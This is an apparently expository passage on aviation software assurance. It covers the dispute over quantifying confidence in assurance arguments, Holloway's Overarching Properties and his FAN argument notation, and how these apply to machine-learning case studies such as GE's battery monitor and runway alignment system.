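In one of their examples, assessors have found that a piece of software meets DO-178C's objectives at Level B, and the conclusion is that the software very likely satisfies its system requirements. The added premises are that qualified people did the assessment, that such an assessment is enough to show that the software meets the objectives, and that meeting the objectives ensures adequate quality for this software. An opponent could deny the last premise if, for example, the software uses neural networks, which the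 standard may not suit. This is essentially the premise that Explicate '78 could not explain.

### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

A regulator deciding whether an argument is strong enough might want a numerical measure of confidence in it, and Rushby (2017) gave a reason for wanting one for DO-178C. Level A has 71 objectives, 33 of which the developer must meet with independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. Level D has 26 objectives, five of them with independence. If the case for Level A software is compelling, the case for Level D software must be less so, and a measure of confidence might show how much less.

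In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016; journal version 2017), Graydon and Holloway collected all the techniques they could find, twelve in fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian belief networks, in which an analyst links claims together and supplies the probability of each one given the others it depends on. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which can distinguish disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The last uses weighted averages.

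For each technique, they examined the evidence its proponents had offered, tried to reproduce the proponents' example, and then altered it to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. They kept the original weights and formulas where possible, which made it harder for anyone to object that they had misused the technique.

They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Two others had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the remaining one was unsuitable. Only two techniques had any empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 master's students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts. Thirteen of the experts agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not test whether it did.

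One counterexample involved a system with 21 hazards and a Dempster–Shafer technique that scores how sufficient the evidence is. With good evidence about every hazard, the safety claim scored 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard strongly negative, the score fell only to 0.765, and the technique still accepted the argument. They then counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what was known about it. The score dropped to 0.079, and the technique rejected the argument.

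In another example, a Bayesian network gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe, based partly on 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered that second figure to 0.1%, the network still gave 86.4% confidence in safety, although almost any hazard could have been missing from the list.

Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to field a critical system until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. A counterexample cannot show that a technique does worse than an expert working without it, and the 2006 study suggests that such experts can disagree a lot. But Graydon and Holloway thought the burden of proof lay with the techniques' proponents, and that people might trust a number more than an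 equally doubtful verbal judgement.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) replied with their own method in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* and defended it again in a March 2026 version. They had previously multiplied the confidence in each premise, which gives about 36% for 20 independent premises at 95% each. Their more cautious method of adding up the doubts gives zero. They now choose the formula according to how the premises are related. The method takes an average when the premises cover different concerns, but confidence can rise when they address the same concerns in different ways.

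The new method also multiplies the result by the confidence in any condition on which the whole step depends. In the hazard list example, multiplying 90% confidence in the other premises by 85% confidence in the list gives 76.5%. The method answers that counterexample well because if confidence in the list falls to almost nothing, so does confidence in safety.

They respond differently to the example with one badly supported hazard. They admit that their method is not very sensitive to one weak premise among many, but they expect a premise with very poor support to fail earlier checks. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for reasons to doubt the argument and check that it is logically sound, and calculate confidence only if it passes. Since the protection comes from the reviewers rather than the calculation, this is close to conceding that the confidence figure should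 not decide whether the argument is accepted.

Bloomfield and Rushby called the objection about counting hazards contrived. They argued that if someone splits a test campaign into ten, each part deserves less confidence than the whole, so the average won't change wildly. That is reasonable for tests, but a single mathematical proof might cover ten versions of a hazard equally well, and splitting that hazard into ten would then raise the average for no good reason. Graydon and Holloway had also asked for experimental evidence that the figures are accurate, and Bloomfield and Rushby offered none.

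The two sides also disagree about logic. Bloomfield and Rushby require each conclusion to follow deductively from its premises, so that it must be true if they are. McCardel and colleagues thought this was generally a mistake in engineering. The argument about the rock would need an extra premise to be deductive: whenever a rock is in that position under those conditions, a rock broke the window. That premise is too strong, since someone could have removed the object that actually broke the window. They preferred to leave the gap visible and write "likely". Both approaches require someone to judge how much the exceptions matter.

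McCardel and colleagues advised readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out that vague words can also mislead, as when officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The pair acknowledged that numbers can mislead too, since managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the *Challenger* disaster despite their engineers' concerns.

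### Whether safety cases and standards work

Nancy Leveson, who developed the STAMP accident model, had a more basic objection to safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases were effective.

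Holloway sees an assurance case as a way to write down what engineers already believe, so that other people can examine it critically. Imagining a well-informed opponent helps address Leveson's concern about bias, but doesn't fully resolve it when the person imagining the opponent also wants the system approved. Holloway largely agrees with her about the lack of evidence, except that he applies the same test to standards such as DO-178C.

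In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, based on a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway described relying on standards as an experiment in which developers build the software and find out later whether the system is safe. The experiment is unplanned because nobody carefully collects the data needed to judge the standard. Holloway had appealed to aviation's good safety record in 2013, but he and Graydon were not convinced by that argument, because careful developers might produce safe software with or without the standards.

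Before anyone can test a standard, they have to decide what it means for one to "work". The workshop produced four main answers:

- The standard limits the uncertainty about whether software is safe or correct. This is the most relevant meaning for a regulator, but serious failures may be too rare to measure.
- It makes developers less likely to make particular mistakes, or more likely to catch them. Researchers could count those mistakes, but the list might not cover the mistakes people make with new technology.
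- It promotes competence, by teaching good practice or by keeping incompetent developers out of the business.
- It gives certifiers leverage to demand a safer design, even if its individual requirements are imperfect.

These definitions could lead to different verdicts on the same standard. Several participants thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. If so, an experiment on those teams might find no benefit, even though the standard was keeping worse teams out. Researchers would also struggle to recruit representative engineers and to get confidential data from companies. Even if they showed that one standard works better than another, they would need to measure how much better before a regulator could decide whether the improvement was worth its cost.

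## The Overarching Properties and the approval of novel technology

A developer who wants to put a neural network on an aircraft can't appeal to DO-178C's long record of use, and much of the standard's guidance fits badly, because the network's behaviour comes from training data rather than from code written to meet each requirement. In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists from industry and government in several countries to a workshop on condensing the existing objectives for software, hardware and whole systems into a small general set. The work led to the Overarching Properties, three properties supposed to be enough to justify approving any product for use on an aircraft, whatever its technology.

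Daw and Holloway date the workshop to December 2005. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the next two meetings were in April and July 2016. Holloway's memorandum *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019) and his slides *The Overarching Properties & Overarching Properties Related Arguments Part 1* (2022) both give the year as 2015. The slides also list Explicate '78 among the project's motivations.

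### Dropping the evaluation criteria

The participants at first called the properties they sought "meta-objectives", but changed the name because it encouraged people to think of them as a shorter version of DO-178C's objectives, which Holloway insists they are not. In September 2016 the group presented three properties at a public workshop in Texas, where, by Holloway's account, reactions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go".

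A regulator also needs some way to tell whether a product has the properties. The group spent most of 2017 and 2018 on criteria for this. Some criteria applied to the finished product, and others to the processes a developer proposed to use. RESSAC, a European research project that shared several members with the group, tried out the properties in case studies, and by the summer of 2018 these had exposed deficiencies in both kinds of criteria. Holloway does not describe the deficiencies. One likely difficulty is that people who write criteria in advance have to know what good evidence looks like, and for a novel technology they often don't.

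The group therefore published the properties without the criteria and turned to explicit arguments. Under this approach, the developer writes out the reasons for believing that the product has the properties, and the regulator judges those reasons. Developers must still define criteria for evidence such as test results, but they can propose ones that suit their product.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

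The three properties are:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: under foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour.
- Innocuity: if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

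The desired behaviour is the needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these, typically a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software that the developer wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions are all the known conditions of use, normal and abnormal. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Holloway and the group avoided familiar words such as "requirements" and "verification" in the properties, because people tend to ignore the definition of a word they think they already know.

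Suppose pilots want a fuel alert to light a lamp when one wing tank holds 200 pounds more fuel than the other. If an engineer specifies 200 kilograms instead, the device lacks Intent, because the lamp will not come on until the difference is more than twice what the pilots wanted. The device can still have Correctness if it does exactly what the engineer specified. It lacks Correctness if it works in the laboratory but fails in the cold at cruising altitude.

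Now suppose the developer built the alert from a purchased module that also contains a maintenance logger nobody asked for. If the logger can flood the aircraft's data network and delay other systems' messages, the device lacks Innocuity. A harmless logger can stay, because Holloway allowed for harmless extras, partly so that developers could reuse existing components.

### Whether three properties are enough

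Holloway explained the reasoning with a thought experiment about Quinn, a perfect oracle who will say only whether a product has each of three properties. If every product with all three properties is suitable, an approver who hears "yes" three times can approve the product without knowing how it was built, or even what the properties mean. Without an oracle, someone has to show that the set of properties is sufficient and that the product has them all. Holloway admitted that nobody had conclusively shown the set to be sufficient. His main evidence was that doubters had been invited since 2016 to describe a product that had all three properties but didn't deserve approval, and by 2019 nobody had done so.

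A product with a poor safety assessment looks like a possible counterexample to the claim that the properties are sufficient. If nobody considered that fuel sloshes to one side in some manoeuvres, no requirement will cover it, and the fuel alert could match everything the stakeholders expressed and still give false alarms. A defender could reply that a proper assessment would have found the problem, so avoiding false alarms is part of the desired behaviour and the device lacks Intent. But if every flaw someone points out counts as a failure of Intent, the claim is almost impossible to refute, and showing Intent becomes the hard part. Holloway also left the safety assessment outside the properties, so they depend on a separate safety process, as DO-178C does.

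### Writing and judging the arguments

An Overarching Properties Related Argument (OPRA) is an argument that a product has one or more of the properties. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) builds its OPRAs by turning each part of a property's definition into a premise. For Innocuity, the three premises are that the developer has identified every part of the product that the requirements don't call for, identified the impact of those parts, and shown that the impact is acceptable.

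Below is a short OPRA for the invented fuel alert, in Holloway's Friendly Argument Notation (FAN). "DIB" stands for defined intended behaviour.

```
Believing
    The fuel alert possesses /Innocuity/
is justified by applying
    The definition of /Innocuity/
to these premises
    The /DIB/ requires every part except the logger
    The logger's only effect is to add network traffic
    The /safety assessment/ shows the traffic is harmless on the ground
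    A switch disconnects the logger in flight
with these bindings
    /Innocuity/ : parts outside the /DIB/ do no unacceptable harm
    /DIB/ : the fuel alert's requirements document, issue 3
    /safety assessment/ : safety report 12, issue 2
unless
    The switch can stick in its ground position unnoticed
```

The line after "applying" is the warrant, which FAN calls the reasoning. The bindings tie terms to definitions or real documents, and the slashes mark those terms wherever they appear. The statement after "unless" is a defeater, a reason someone might have for rejecting the conclusion. A reviewer who worries that the switch might stick can ask for evidence that it doesn't.

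Any premise that the audience doubts becomes the conclusion of a further argument. For instance, the developer could support the premise that the logger is the only extra part by tracing every other part to a requirement. Wasson and Holloway think that people can no longer follow an argument once it has somewhere between tens and a few hundred of these steps. They also warn against putting one conclusion above a long row of premises that are each supported directly by evidence, which they call "an uninterrogated graphical checklist".

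Holloway's preference for text over diagrams is partly personal. In 2008 he wrote that people who prefer words to pictures may find GSN diagrams confusing and hard to draw, and that this was certainly true of him. He also pointed out that lawyers and philosophers, who argue for a living, mostly write prose, and that the clearest safety case in the 2006 fallacy study was in prose. He predicted that text would eventually become the main way to write safety cases. No experiment had compared the notations, and he thought one would be very difficult to design.

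Heavner and Holloway (2017), in *Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined*, cited psychological studies of reading suggesting that newcomers to a subject learn more from a fully explicit text, while readers who know the subject benefit from filling some gaps themselves. They therefore proposed giving newcomers a format like a paper's outline and experts a table, without claiming that either format was better overall.

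*The Friendly Argument Notation (FAN)* (Holloway, 2023) revised the 2020 version of the notation. Writers can now put "is required by" instead of "is justified by" to show that they think the premises guarantee the conclusion. They can also leave out the reasoning and go straight to the premises. This saves effort when the connection is obvious, but it is odd for Holloway to allow it, since his main complaint about DO-178C was its lack of informative warrants. Holloway knew of at least five organisations that used FAN internally, though their work was confidential. He considered software tools for it much less important than getting the ideas right.

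To judge an argument, Holloway and Wasson (2021), in *A Primer on Argument Assessment*, suggest asking four questions about each step:

- Is the syntax proper?
- Are the premises acceptable?
- Is the reasoning acceptable?
- Is saying "yes" to the conclusion justified?

The fuel alert's argument has the proper form. An argument that used the 2023 option of omitting the reasoning would not, because one of the syntax checks is whether the reasoning is stated. A reviewer might reject the premise about the logger's only effect, since the logger could also take processing time away from the alert. The answer to the last question depends on how much confidence the approver needs, which may be more if a failure of the device could be catastrophic. After checking every step, the reviewer checks that each chain of support ends in premises that people accept.

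Holloway and Wasson chose questions over criteria because they suspected that criteria would encourage a "checklist mentality", though they admitted they had no evidence for this. They also did not claim that anyone had used the method on a real project. Reviewers in the 2006 study often disagreed, so it would be useful to know whether reviewers who ask these questions agree more often.

### Abstraction and checklists

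Some critics say the properties are too abstract to be practical. Daw and Holloway reply with 14 examples, six involving conventional systems, three software tools and five machine learning. They conclude that "real and realistic projects" are using the properties successfully.

The examples show that engineers can write arguments about the properties, but they are weaker evidence that the arguments help a regulator decide. Several are demonstrations or exercises after the fact, such as the argument for SAFEGUARD, an existing system for keeping drones inside a permitted area. Daw and Holloway do not report that a regulator approved any of the 14 examples on the basis of the properties. They also cite a comparison of arguments at Levels A and D for an aircraft's auxiliary power unit as evidence that the approach scales with criticality. But they had published that comparison, with Scott Beecher,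 as *Leveling Arguments: Easier Said Than Done*, a title that suggests adapting arguments to different levels is difficult.

Other people expect the properties to fit the way certification works now, in which a developer and a regulator agree on a plan to meet fixed objectives and later confirm that the developer followed it. Daw and Holloway call this a checklist approach and think it works well for mature technology. They argue that for new technology, people have not yet agreed on the objectives, so the developer also has to propose and justify them.

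This is a good reason not to start with a checklist, but it also makes approval less predictable. A company that follows DO-178C knows roughly what it must produce, while one that writes an OPRA may discover late in the project that the regulator rejects a premise. Holloway advised developers not to wait until the end to engage with regulators. The properties are optional. In 2019 Holloway wrote that they would supplement existing guidance rather than replace it, and suggested that developers could start with an existing guidance document as their process for achieving the properties. A checklist can still be part of an OPRA, as long as someone argues that completing it is enough.

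### Holloway on machine learning

Holloway's main statements about AI appear in co-authored works. In 2022, Wasson and Holloway used the running example of an imaginary drone with machine-learning software that chooses manoeuvres to avoid collisions. They wrote that testing against requirements and measuring how much of the program's structure the tests exercise are less meaningful for such software, or don't apply at all. A test can execute every line of a neural network's code and reveal little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on numbers set during training.

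Wasson and Holloway then sketched an argument that an unspecified probabilistic method is fit to verify the drone's software because it has properties X and Y, which were placeholders for machine learning researchers to fill in. They acknowledged that there were few leads on how to show that a learned system has no unintended behaviour. Engineers can contain such behaviour by surrounding the system with other safeguards. Wasson and Holloway considered this helpful, but wanted the behaviour to be prevented.

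By 2025 Daw and Holloway were recommending the properties as a "much-needed common language" for judging AI, but they warned against equating them with familiar goals such as robustness. They placed the required degree of robustness under Intent, the tests that demonstrate it under Correctness, and safety on inputs outside the tested range under Innocuity.

Innocuity concerns *parts* of the implementation that the requirements don't call for, like the logger in the fuel alert. A neural network usually has no such separable part, because the same numbers produce both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour. Anyone arguing for a network's Innocuity must therefore either reinterpret "part" to include behaviour or rely on safeguards outside the network.

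### The machine learning case studies

The most informative of the five machine learning cases is a battery health monitor. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a GE Research report for the FAA, describes a backup supply that powers an aircraft's data recorder for several minutes if the normal supply fails. Two neural networks predict the battery's charge and health, which avoids unnecessary charging cycles and lets the battery go longer between maintenance. According to Daw and Holloway, later work on the monitor established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because the data were not fully representative.

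The 2023 report suggests why this might happen. The team trained the networks on a public dataset about lithium-ion batteries. Accurate predictions on that dataset support Correctness only if its batteries and conditions resemble those on the aircraft. Intent is probably harder to show as well, because the developers have to specify which conditions the networks must handle, and the team's requirements came to depend partly on the data it had. Innocuity may have been easier to show because the hazards were minor.

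GE's researchers give a more favourable account of the same case. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) write that their arguments for the monitor "sufficiently considered all safety risks" and showed that the approach was viable. Both accounts can be true, since an argument can list everything a developer needs to show even if the developer cannot yet show all of it.

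Daw and Holloway describe the other four cases more briefly:

- For a neural network that detects peripherals, the properties revealed difficulties in specifying the conditions the system must handle and in covering them with tests.
- For a vision system that guides landings, the argument covers the quality of the training data and the detection of unfamiliar inputs.
- For a collision avoidance network that imitates an already validated table, the argument combines formal verification with safeguards that operate in flight.
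- For an engine monitor, the argument connects evidence about the model's behaviour to the safety goals of the whole system.

Holloway co-wrote the study of the last three. He is not among the authors of the GE reports, whose conclusions are GE's own.

The 2026 GE report examines a harder case, a hypothetical system that uses cameras on the nose and wings to line an aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the flight management system and autopilot steer. The team assumed the system was at Level A. It chose the case from four candidates, giving publishability a weight of nine, safety criticality a weight of one, and the maturity of the verification evidence a weight of zero. Those weights are reasonable for research on how to construct an argument, but the result does little to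 show whether anyone could gather enough evidence to support the argument at Level A. Paul and colleagues call for more work on whether the approach is robust and practical.

### Regulators and standards groups

The same report states that the FAA and NASA are considering the properties as the basis for an alternative way to approve software that existing guidance doesn't suit. It carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. So in July 2026, more than ten years after the first workshop, the properties were still a research proposal in the United States. The report mentions no product that the FAA has approved through them.

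The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own framework for AI, which lists objectives that developers should meet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes processes for meeting these objectives and tries the processes on a collision avoidance system. A list of objectives is closer to DO-178C than to the Overarching Properties, but a developer could use evidence gathered for EASA in an OPRA.

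The standards bodies are also writing objectives-style guidance, in a joint document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) describe a draft that was then going through ballots and consultation. The first issue covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C. This would exclude GE's runway system and any other machine learning at Levels A and B, so developers of the most critical systems would need another route to approval, such as an OPRA.
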